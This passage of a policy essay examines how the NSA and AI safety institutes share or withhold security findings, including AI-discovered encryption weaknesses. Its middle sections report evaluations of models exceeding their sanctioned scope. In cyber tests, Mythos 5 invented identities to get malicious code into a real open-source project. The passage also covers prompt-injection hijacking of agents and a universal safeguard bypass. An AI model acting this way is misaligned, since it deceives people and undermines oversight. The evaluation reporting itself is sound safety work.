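It is also unclear how much Britain received. "Valid" suggests that British mathematicians had checked the result, and GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, employs some of the few people who could. But Whitehouse may have been relying on American checks. Britain did not bring forward its timetable, which asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. This could mean that the Americans had told Britain little, or that the details were not very alarming. But Britain also had less to change, because its date was already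 close to the American ones and about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

On the day of Whitehouse's remarks, the NCSC published advice on cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that one encryption method can easily replace another. Any government or hospital can read and follow *Cryptographic agility* (NCSC, 2026) without knowing what the secret weaknesses are.

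It is not established what the United States told Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, France, Japan and the European Union, or when. The first three belong to the Five Eyes with Britain and may well have had the same briefing, but a British official's account of Britain's channel is not evidence of that. CyberScoop reported that the Five Eyes had issued a joint warning earlier in 2026 that advanced AI hacking abilities would become widely available within months. The American agencies issued the December warning on their own. Haste could explain the difference, because five governments need longer than one to agree on a text, and VandeHei reports that the NSA published sooner than even the companies expected.

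### The request to stop looking

Besides managing the announcement, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and both did, according to a New York Times report of 3 December. Reuters' sources said Google had done the same. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied. In their statement of 5 December, the companies did not mention a pause. They said only that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were strengthening safeguards to stop models from helping with new attacks.

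According to Geo News, the agency has shown AI companies proposals that go further. They would require American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses, and give the NSA a first look at any significant result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the tightest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried to control the export of encryption programs and eventually failed.

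The proposals could keep allied governments from learning about weaknesses in encryption they rely on. Suppose a French mathematician at an American AI company uses the company's model to find another encryption weakness. The company shows it to the NSA first, the government classifies it, and the mathematician, who has no American clearance, is no longer allowed to read her own work. She could not warn the French government about a weakness in the encryption that protects French hospitals. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers already risk losing access to their work in this way.

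Officials' main reason for the pause seems to be fear of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, and he points out that the companies are responsible for their own security. A stolen method would be harder to deal with than a stolen exploit such as EternalBlue, because defenders would need years to replace the encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast on 6 December that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

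Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune on 4 December for careful disclosure without slowing research. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay the next day to support the point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her position allows methods to be kept secret while defenders prepare, but it is much harder to reconcile with asking the people most likely to find the next weakness to stop looking.

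Soghoian made the same objection to Reuters more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

Whether the pause makes sense depends largely on how a rival would get the knowledge. The pause is useful protection if China would have to steal it, but mainly keeps defenders ignorant if Chinese researchers can find it themselves. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that independent discovery is a real danger, though both had models stronger than anything on sale. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern models in general, not their skill at mathematics, but if they hold for mathematics too, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead.

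Pausing this research could also weaken the remedy, which is to move to post-quantum encryption. Cryptographers trust an encryption method only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and the post-quantum methods are fairly new. In its paper of 30 November, Anthropic examined the mathematics behind some of them. It found no practical attack but wrote that the results lowered its long-term confidence in that mathematics. A government would want to know this before it moved every hospital to the new methods. It is unclear whether the NSA's request covers this kind of research or only attacks on older encryption.

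### Protective delay or a code-breaker's head start

The public warning suggests that the delay was protective. The NSA told everyone to replace their encryption, including the foreign armies and ministries whose messages it wants to read. An agency that cared only about reading those messages would have kept quiet as long as it could. The sequence also resembles a well-run embargo, with a private report, a period of preparation, and a public warning that included a remedy but no instructions for an attack. The companies used the time to plan as well, and both now intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

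Still, the NSA may have lost less from the warning than it appears. Changing encryption methods does not protect messages the agency has already recorded, and poorer or slower states will keep using the old methods well into the 2030s. If an attack takes enormous computing power, the NSA is one of the few organizations that could carry it out. In the decision model, the warning does not eliminate V. The secret was also becoming hard to keep. At least three companies were working on the problem, and The Information, a technology news site, had reported OpenAI's pause two days before the government spoke. Officials who wanted to withhold everything might have concluded that they no longer could.

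Soghoian raises the more serious possibility that the NSA found the weaknesses long before the companies did and had been using them. If so, the country could have had years to make a change it must now make in a hurry. He stresses that only people with access to classified information could know whether this happened. Whitehouse called the discovery "new", but that is only weak evidence against the idea, because the NSA might not have told Britain about an earlier success.

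Nothing public shows whether the VEP's board considered any of this. Soghoian doubts that the process covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption, and the charter's rule on NSA-approved cryptography does not cover weaknesses that companies find.

On present evidence, protective delay is a better explanation for the decision to warn than strategic withholding. The NSA may still have used the findings in the meantime. Silence about a software flaw looks suspicious once the flaw is patched, but the equivalent here is moving to new encryption, which will take between four and nine years. Until then, publishing the methods would endanger anyone who hadn't moved, which is a good reason for secrecy, but those people's messages would also remain worth reading. For most of that period, silence would be consistent with either protecting them or spying on them.

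The dates and contents of the allied briefings could show sooner which of the two motives applied. If the NSA told its allies during the summer which encryption to replace first, it was treating their systems as worth protecting. It would look worse if work on American systems began before the allies were told. On 1 October the NSA announced new post-quantum measures for the government's most sensitive systems, citing the threat from quantum computers. The measures may have been routine work under the June order, or a first response to the AI findings with quantum computers given as the reason. An internal memorandum explaining the measures would help show which.

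It would also help to know what the NSA asked the companies to hand over. To advise hospitals and banks, the agency needs to know which encryption methods are weak and roughly what an attack would cost, with enough of the mathematics to check the claim. A request for software tuned to run the attack cheaply on thousands of chips would go beyond this and suggest that somebody intended to read messages, although a defender might also want such software to measure the danger precisely.

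If the terms of the proposed first look become public, they will also be informative. A rule that gave the NSA thirty days to assess a finding and then required it to brief allied governments would be compatible with protective delay. If the agency could instead keep a finding indefinitely, without even a vote, it would have the discretion that the VEP was supposed to limit.

NIST has promised a faster schedule for retiring the old standards, which may provide the first visible evidence. If the schedule identifies the weak methods, hospitals in Canada and France will know what to replace first, but so will every government whose messages the NSA wants to read.

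## What AI institutes owe their partners and what they may hold back

Allied governments that heard early about the encryption weaknesses probably heard from the NSA. Most evaluation findings come from an AI institute testing a model. The institutes have signed several documents about working with partners abroad, but none of the published ones obliges an institute to pass on any particular finding, even a dangerous result that a partner such as Canada might expect to be told about automatically.

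### Where a finding can stop

Suppose the American AI centre tests an unreleased model in March 2027, and the model breaks into the hospital program in seven out of ten attempts. One of the testers wants to warn Canada's AI institute.

She has to start with the developer's contract. The testing agreements are voluntary, and Nextgov/FCW reported that the government renegotiated the May 2026 agreements to support the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Their detailed terms are mostly private. In September the White House had still not released its framework for early access, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Canadian officials therefore can't tell whether a developer may block a warning or only keep its trade secrets out of it. The answer may matter less than it seems, because a developer that dislikes what the centre did with one model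 can decline to supply the next.

The centre then does its own review, in which colleagues will ask whether seven out of ten is a reliable figure and whether anyone could learn from the report how to attack a hospital. More senior officials can also intervene, as they reportedly did when they paused the centre's public reports in June 2026.

A security agency may then classify the result, perhaps because the test used a technique that the NSA had seen in a real intrusion. The tester could no longer discuss it with a Canadian colleague who lacked clearance, and originator control would limit what a colleague with clearance could do with it. The NSA might still tell its Canadian counterpart, the CSE. The CSE could then have the warning while the Canadian institute that studies AI risks did not.

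The agreement with Canada matters only if all these people approve sharing the finding. Any of them may refuse, and no published rule requires them to give Canada a reason or disclose that the finding exists.

### What the documents promise

The American and British institutes signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's summary of its main points, says they "intend to" share information about all their work, as far as national law, regulations and contracts allow. Because contracts are included, a developer's non-disclosure agreement takes priority over the partnership. The most specific item is a plan for at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The summary does not mention access to unreleased models.

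Governments choose such verbs carefully. British drafters reserve "shall" for treaties and use "will" in memoranda that are not meant to be legally binding. "Intend to" is weaker than either. The table compares the wording on sharing in the main public texts.

| Text | What the parties would share | Wording | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK memorandum, 2024 | Information across all their activities | "intend to" | Laws, regulations and contracts |
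| Canada-UK ministerial statement, 2024 | Information on their work on AI safety standards | "will" | Covers standards, not test results |
| Founding meeting of the international network, 2024 | Research, results of domestic tests, ways to interpret tests, technical tools | "committed" | "as appropriate" |
| US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 | Best practice in measurement, and staff | "intend to" | Not legally binding; either side may leave |

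The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* uses its firmest wording for the least sensitive material. The two governments "will" regularly exchange information about standards, while their institutes only "intend" to work together on research.

The Technology Prosperity Deal is newer than the 2024 memorandum but narrower on this point. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes it as a way to strengthen and refocus the partnership between the institutes. Under the full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two institutes would work on measurement and standards, try to understand the most advanced models better, and exchange staff, but no clause covers sharing findings with each other. The deal's start also depends on progress on a trade deal, and newspapers reported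 in December 2025 that Washington had suspended it over trade disagreements. If either government gives notice and they can't agree on an end date, the arrangement ends after 180 days. The deal does not change earlier agreements, so on paper the 2024 memorandum's broader intention to share does not depend on the trade dispute.

The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by DSIT, the British institute's parent department. The new name fairly describes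 the members' joint work, which is mostly working out how to test models well.

By February 2026 the network's institutes had not settled what to tell each other. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published on the network's behalf, listed what evaluators should and should not share as an open question. Canada's institute offered an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?* in July, when the network met in Seoul. The paper recommends openness as the default. The public would get enough to understand a result, the developer would get full details of any weakness, and trusted bodies such as partner governments would get something in between, under controls. The paper names the network's members among the bodies that could securely receive a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards.

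This is the closest thing the network has to a rule for warning partners, but it appears in a blog post and uses the verb "could", which creates no obligation. The network's first formal guidance, also finished in July, covers how to choose tests, compare results and draw out a model's full abilities, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

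Thurnherr (2025) makes a more restrictive proposal in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. She sorts information by what the two leading institutes would gain or risk by giving it to the whole network. She argues that they should share testing standards and software freely. Before a model's release, they should keep their results on it from the network, though they might tell a trusted ally privately. After release, they should decide case by case whether to share those results. She fears that a leak would help rival companies and states, and that developers would stop cooperating.

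Those are real risks, but her tables have no column for what happens to a partner that isn't told. She does note that an early report of a stolen model could help other institutes prepare. Otherwise, the framework leaves out the harm to partners, much as the VEP's charter does. Under the framework, the tester's warning about the hospital program would reach most of the network only after attackers could use the model too.

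### What the institutes have shared in practice

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described about a year of testing by the American and British institutes. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarised both accounts. The American institute had found two new flaws in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block the attack. The testers then combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents, which hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. This combined attack took over another user's agent half the time. The attacker could then have controlled any computer the agent could reach in that session.

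From May to August, the British institute looked for ways to get help with biological weapons from GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards, versions of the models without any protections, and internal policy guidance. The British institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, also found a universal bypass of Claude's safeguards that was serious enough for Anthropic to restructure the whole safeguard system instead of patching it. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the institutes had access to its systems at various stages of development.

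The cooperation clearly worked as security testing, but it is less impressive as an example of sharing with partners. The two institutes that received access made the findings themselves, and the companies chose when and how to describe them in public. These accounts don't show whether Canada or Japan learned of the bypass while it still worked. UK AISI said one purpose of its safeguards work was to help "governments" understand AI's risks, but it didn't name the governments it had told.

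The network's joint exercises involved more countries and fewer secrets. NIST announced the findings of the first exercise in November 2024. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore had examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, for its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent things not in a document it had been given.

Singapore led the second exercise, in 2025. The participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, to see whether the models would help with crimes or leak private data. Protections worked better in some languages than in others, and automated judges did not always agree with human ones. The third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. It used public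 tests, and the participants were more interested in how to run them than in how the models scored. The published reports on the second and third exercises do not list the United States among the participants.

These exercises avoided most of the obstacles that the Canadian warning would face. Anyone could download most of the models, so the testers needed no confidential contract, and the tasks contained little that an agency would want to classify. The exercises are useful practice, and a shared method means that Canada can trust a British result when it receives one, but they are weak evidence of how members would treat a finding that one of them wanted to keep.

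### What Britain publishes, and what it leaves out

The British institute has become much more open about individual models. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names, so partners could see how dangerous the models were but couldn't identify them. In April 2026 it named Claude Mythos Preview within about a week of Anthropic's announcement. According to the UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

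The institute acknowledged that the test did not show whether the model could beat a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The institute warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it got stuck on ordinary office computers before it reached the equipment.

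The post did not describe the individual attacks or include the test tasks, which fits the Canadian institute's advice to keep such material away from attackers and out of training data. A partner can still learn a good deal from the scores, but they are imprecise when based on few attempts. The Canadian post asks evaluators to report a confidence interval, the range within which the true success rate probably lies, and gives 74 to 89 per cent as the range for a score of 83 out of 100. The same calculation for three successes in ten gives a range of 11 to 60 per cent. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts on the same simulation a few weeks later, which is too close to three in ten to show which model was better with so few attempts.

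On 1 December 2026 the institute reported a much clearer result, on a harder network called Zero Energy. It had built the network in consultation with the NCSC and had not planted any way to break in. The UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 12 out of 12 completed runs, which puts its true success rate above roughly 76 per cent. The median run cost $168.

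The network again had no active defenders, and the institute admitted that a set-up mistake had given the models more initial access than it intended. The UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. A Canadian hospital could nevertheless read the warning on the same day as a British one, and could just as easily follow the NCSC's call to reassess its resilience at once.

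Britain's AI Security Institute does not publish all its evaluation findings. In a 2026 comparison of open and closed models, it mentioned internal evaluations from 2025 in which open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months. By late 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems but had published separate reports on far fewer. Outsiders can't tell what it told its partners about the rest.

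### Critical reports on Chinese models

The American centre's most prominent evaluations have been of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

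The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 was more favourable. *Policy Pulse* reported that the centre had used 285 hacking challenges, among other tests, and found the model the most capable yet from China, but about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. The British institute estimated that leading open models lagged by four to seven months. The two institutes used different tests and comparison models, so the gap between their figures doesn't show that either is wrong. It helps a partner to have both, particularly because one came from an agency whose tasks include assessing America's competitors.

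The centre has published less about American models. In late 2024 its predecessor published joint evaluations with Britain of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including scores. The centre itself appears not to have published a comparable report devoted to one American model since then, although its DeepSeek evaluations used American models for comparison. Partners have otherwise had to rely on what the companies chose to say about the centre's tests.

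There are several innocent explanations. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the centre needs no contract to test them or permission to criticise them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. American developers already issue long safety reports on their own models, so a government report on them may add less, and the centre's small staff can't write up everything.

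Britain's practice makes the contract a less convincing excuse. The UK AISI also depends on voluntary access to American models, yet it publishes unwelcome results about them. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release, tried unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that these attacks took place entirely in simulation. The institute also compares American models with Chinese ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* used one comparison to show that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with the American model Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The British contracts may be looser, but the 2024 reports suggest that American developers would have accepted similar publicity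 at home.

National preference, which officials stated fairly openly, is the most likely explanation for the pattern, though the practical difficulties probably contributed. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have suppressed a bad result. If the centre tested five American and five Chinese models, found serious faults in two of each and published only its findings on the Chinese ones, everything it published would be true, but a Canadian hospital choosing between the models would still get the wrong impression. This is partly why Canada's institute asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

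### What an institute gains by telling a partner

An institute that works closely with an intelligence agency may come under pressure to keep quiet about a test method that spies could use. It may also want to protect companies in its own country. The Technology Prosperity Deal commits both governments to promoting exports of their AI, and a report that an American model is easy to misuse could make it harder to sell in Canada. Thurnherr adds a scientific argument for some independence, which is that institutes using the same methods will all make the same mistakes. This argument supports letting partners run their own tests more than it supports hiding the results.

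Reciprocity, however, is a reason to share. Suppose Britain sends the American centre findings worth 30 a year, in arbitrary units, and keeping one finding from Britain would be worth 12 to American intelligence. If there is an even chance that Britain finds out and stops sharing for a year, the expected loss from withholding is 15, so the centre does better to share. Canada, with a smaller institute, might send findings worth 6 a year. At the same odds, the expected loss from withholding the same finding from Canada is only 3, so the centre does better to withhold it.

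Reciprocity therefore protects partners that have something to offer, and these are not usually the partners that most need a warning. Sweden's codebreakers also benefited from reciprocity in the Crypto AG affair. Canada has more leverage than this example suggests, because it also belongs to the Five Eyes and could hold back other intelligence. Kenya belongs to the network but not to the Five Eyes, so it has very little leverage.

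The American centre also has a practical reason to maintain Britain's cooperation. The British institute is much better funded, and developers use its findings to repair models that Americans rely on. A reputation for keeping secrets would damage that cooperation and the centre's efforts to get other countries to adopt American standards.

Britain depends on Americans too, because American companies make nearly all the models it most wants to test. This gives it a reason to be polite about them. In the summer of 2026, its AI Security Institute published the account of unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, which covered 122 runs by seven models. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. It had invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source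 project to accept malicious code. Weeks after the institute published the account, Anthropic declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before release.

There is no evidence that this was a punishment. Anthropic had accepted part of the blame for the incident, paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its controls, which could explain the decision. It was also limiting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but Ticong points out that the institute had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic. Other institutes may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that they could be treated the same way if they are candid.

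### When Washington asked to go first

On 25 September news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the justification "because they're American companies". According to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had kept a model from the institute.

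The request didn't break the 2024 memorandum, at least as the British government summarised it, because the institutes had never promised each other unreleased models. The request also went to the companies rather than the American centre, so Britain had no partner to complain to about a broken promise.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer attitude to international safety work. By December the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which would normally require OpenAI's help, though it may have done so after the model's release.

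The stated reason was protective delay, but a head start of a few weeks would have protected Americans by letting their banks and hospitals repair their systems first. British ones would have been exposed for longer than if both had started together. The Americans would also have lost the chance that British testers would find a bypass in time for the developer to fix it before release. That may be why the administration changed its mind, but no official explanation is public.

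No documented case shows an AI institute withholding a finding from a partner to gain an advantage over it. This request is the closest on record, but it came from the White House rather than an institute, it concerned models rather than findings, and officials gave a defensive reason for it.

The lack of a known case of withholding is only mildly reassuring, because the oldest institutes date from 2023 and a partner that never received a finding would seldom know it had missed one. The findings most worth hiding are also the most likely to leave the institute's control, because a security agency will classify them. If the United States kept a finding from Canada for its intelligence value, the NSA would probably make that decision, and the AI centre's own records might show only that a test was completed.

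## Commitments that could limit withholding

States have promised to warn one another about some dangers they would rather keep quiet, including reactor accidents and disease outbreaks. AI institutes could model commitments on those promises. The wording of the promises varies widely, and governments' compliance with them varies even more. Both matter in judging whether a similar commitment would get Canada a warning about an AI model.

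### A default and a deadline

The simplest commitment makes disclosure the default and sets a deadline for it. At present, somebody has to justify telling Canada about a finding. Under this commitment, if the American AI centre found that a model could break into the hospital program, it would have to tell Canada within, say, five business days unless it could justify a delay.

Two international agreements work roughly this way. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell other countries, and radiation alarms at a Swedish power station revealed the accident two days later. Governments adopted a treaty by September. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state to "forthwith notify" other states if radiation from an accident might reach them and the release could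 matter for their safety. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

The International Health Regulations set a stricter deadline. The current text, in the World Health Organization's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), requires a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. Officials assess whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must report the event. AI institutes could use a similar test, since it would make it harder for an official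 to justify withholding a finding.

Governments keep this promise imperfectly. Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, questioned the offices that send these notices, and 121 of 196 replied. Sixty-nine per cent usually sent a notice within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that the rules required one, and 28 per cent took 48 to 72 hours. More than a third needed clearance from other ministries first. Forty per cent thought worry about their country's image could affect how promptly they reported, and 33 per cent mentioned tourism or trade. Only 5 per cent admitted ever deciding not to report a possible emergency. The true record is probably worse, because officials were describing their own offices and countries could choose whether to answer.

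The survey closed in November 2019. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (January 2026) says that local delays in reporting COVID-19 set back the global response by several weeks.

A deadline's effectiveness depends on what event starts it. A health ministry's 24 hours begin once it has assessed the outbreak, so an AI institute under a similar rule could delay disclosure by assessing a model for months. Stalling would be harder if the deadline ran from when a second tester reproduced the result.

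The United Nations has a norm on reporting software flaws, but it sets no deadline. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies, and the General Assembly endorsed their report. The norm isn't binding, and it creates no system for checking compliance. A state could encourage others to report flaws while keeping its own secret. A diplomat could cite the norm to argue that secrecy needs a justification, but it does very little to protect a hospital that runs flawed software.

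### A warning without the method

A state that won't reveal how an attack works may still be willing to reveal that one exists. The nuclear convention supports a commitment that requires only the second kind of disclosure. A notice under the convention must cover the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely development, the radiation released and the protective measures taken or planned. It does not have to include the reactor's blueprints, and the sender can supply information in confidence.

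The equivalent for an AI finding might be: "A model due for release in June can break into common medical-imaging programs without help. Install overdue patches and take old scanners off the network." A hospital can act on this, and an attacker learns little from it.

The decision model suggests why states need an obligation to send even that much. For the flaw with the long user name, secrecy was worth 60, p was 0.5, H_own was 80 and H_partner was 70. If a private warning cut H_partner to 20 but raised p to 0.55 because it might leak, Canada's expected harm would fall from 35 to 11, while America's would rise from 40 to 44. A purely selfish United States would not send the warning, although doing so would add only 4 to its own expected harm and remove 24 from Canada's.

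A state that counted harm to Canadians fully would send the warning, but having that option also changes what it does with the flaw. If it couldn't warn Canada, it would tell the vendor, because the expected harm of 75 exceeds 60. The warning lowers the expected harm to 0.55 × (80 + 20) = 55, which is below 60, so the state warns Canada and keeps the flaw. Countries outside the arrangement then get neither a warning nor the patch they would otherwise have received.

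A warning can also be too vague to help defenders, such as advice to "review your systems", or so precise that it reveals the flaw, such as advice to block long user names. AI has narrowed the range between the two, because an attacker who learns that a particular log-in screen has a flaw can now have a model search for it overnight. This is a bigger problem for software flaws than for measured capabilities, where the warning contains nearly everything a defender needs and there is no hidden flaw for an attacker to find.

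### Exceptions and the partner's case

No government will promise to share everything, but governments could agree on a closed list of reasons for withholding and commit to sharing any finding that none of them covers. Political embarrassment would not be on the list. Commercial confidentiality might allow a government to leave a description of a developer's filters out of a warning, but not to withhold the warning.

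The health regulations contain such a list, though it protects the state that reports. WHO normally may not make a state's notice generally available to other states until one of several conditions applies, such as confirmed international spread or evidence that the state can't contain the outbreak. The offices that report evidently want this protection, since 53 per cent of those surveyed by Packer and colleagues thought concern about what WHO would do with their information could affect how promptly they reported.

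The nuclear convention requires states to report accidents at listed facilities, including any reactor "wherever located", but the list omits nuclear weapons, where secrecy is greatest. States "may" report accidents outside the list. The five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report weapons accidents anyway, but this commitment is voluntary. An AI agreement could easily have the same gap, covering tests by civilian institutes while leaving states free to withhold results from the NSA's classified benchmark.

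A single vague exception can be worse than several clear ones. If a state may withhold anything "sensitive", it will classify what it wants to keep secret and then cite the classification as its reason for withholding it.

Partners could also ask for a seat on the board that decides whether to withhold findings, or at least a right to be heard. The nearest existing proposal comes from a Council on Foreign Relations task force, in a 2022 report quoted at length by the security news site OODA Loop. The task force wanted Washington to help its coalition partners set up equities processes like the American one and to develop common practices for them. It noted that the Netherlands had announced a process without releasing any details.

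More boards would be better than none, but the British, Canadian and Australian processes all put the home country first, and adding boards built on that pattern would not give foreign hospitals any more weight. Lindsey Polley's 2021 RAND dissertation addresses this problem more directly. Polley's interviews supported the claim that the American board lacked a robust view of how its decisions affect partner countries, and that nobody considered foreign civilians at all. The State Department is responsible for representing these interests. Polley wanted to expand the charter's section on international partnerships, which consists of one question.

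It is hard to imagine the United States giving a foreign official a vote on its spying tools. The official would also learn about every flaw on the agenda, so their country would in effect be told before the board had discussed whether to tell it. A more realistic option is to require an American official to put the partner country's case in writing before each decision, so that an inspector can later check whether anyone answered it. The board might still ignore the official. Giving a partner such as Canada its own right to be heard has a more basic problem, because Canada can't ask for a hearing about a finding it doesn't know exists.

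### Review and published counts

In an independent review, someone who can see a finding but has no use for it considers whether it should be withheld. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner already does this for withheld software flaws. An equivalent for AI would need access to the institute's findings and to any that a security agency had taken over. Otherwise, transferring the most sensitive findings to an agency would exempt them from review.

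But a reviewer normally works for one country. The British commissioner can criticise GCHQ to British ministers but has no mandate to tell Canada what GCHQ kept from it. The oversight bodies of the Five Eyes countries compare methods in a council, where they could agree on how to check withheld AI findings. They would still need permission from the agencies they inspect to discuss the findings themselves.

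Publishing counts is an easier commitment. An institute might report that it made 40 serious findings in a year, shared 31 with partners on time, delayed 6 and still holds 3, the oldest of them for fourteen months. None of these numbers would help an attacker. They would be much better than the VEP's single published page, which gave the number of flaws disclosed but not the number kept.

Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, complained at the 2026 World Health Assembly that reporting on the International Health Regulations was fragmented and incomplete. It wanted more information on verification requests that had gone unanswered for more than 24 hours, and on why they had.

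A count of findings is easy to game unless everyone agrees on what counts as one finding. An institute that finds one serious bypass could record ten trivial variants of it as separate findings, share those, withhold the serious one and report a sharing rate of 91 per cent. Reporting the severity grade and age of each withheld finding would make this harder.

### Telling several governments at once

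Developers could report dangerous findings to several institutes on the same day, so that no single government could keep a finding from the others. For example, if Anthropic discovered that a new model could break into the hospital program, it would tell the American, British and Canadian institutes together.

Parts of this already exist. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of their most advanced models at about the time of release. Several also let the American and British institutes test those models. The tool that Longpre and colleagues built can send one report of an AI flaw to many recipients.

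The design depends on governments not interfering with the developers. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until Americans had reviewed them, and the NSA's reported proposals for cryptography would give the agency the first look at significant results. A company based in California will find it hard to refuse such a request, so its promise to tell the Canadian government on the same day is most useful for findings that the US government doesn't much care about. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely.

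### When a reporting duty feeds a stockpile

A government that requires people to report weaknesses to it may learn of some it would like to use. China's rule on software flaws, in force since September 2021, is the clearest case. Companies must report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Nobody may give undisclosed details to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

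If a firm in Shanghai had made the hospital program, and Ana told the firm about the long user name on a Monday, the ministry would know about the flaw by Wednesday. The patch might take six weeks, and during that time the Chinese state would know, without having searched for it, a way into every hospital abroad that used the program.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council in 2023 that bodies linked to China's main civilian intelligence agency receive flaws collected under the rule. The Council on Foreign Relations task force thought the new rules appeared to have significantly improved China's offensive abilities, though that effect is hard to separate from other causes. It is clearer how the state treats those who report a flaw elsewhere first. According to the passage OODA Loop quotes, a researcher at Alibaba reported Log4Shell to the maintainers of the logging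 software that contained it. The ministry then suspended cooperation with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not reported the flaw in China first.

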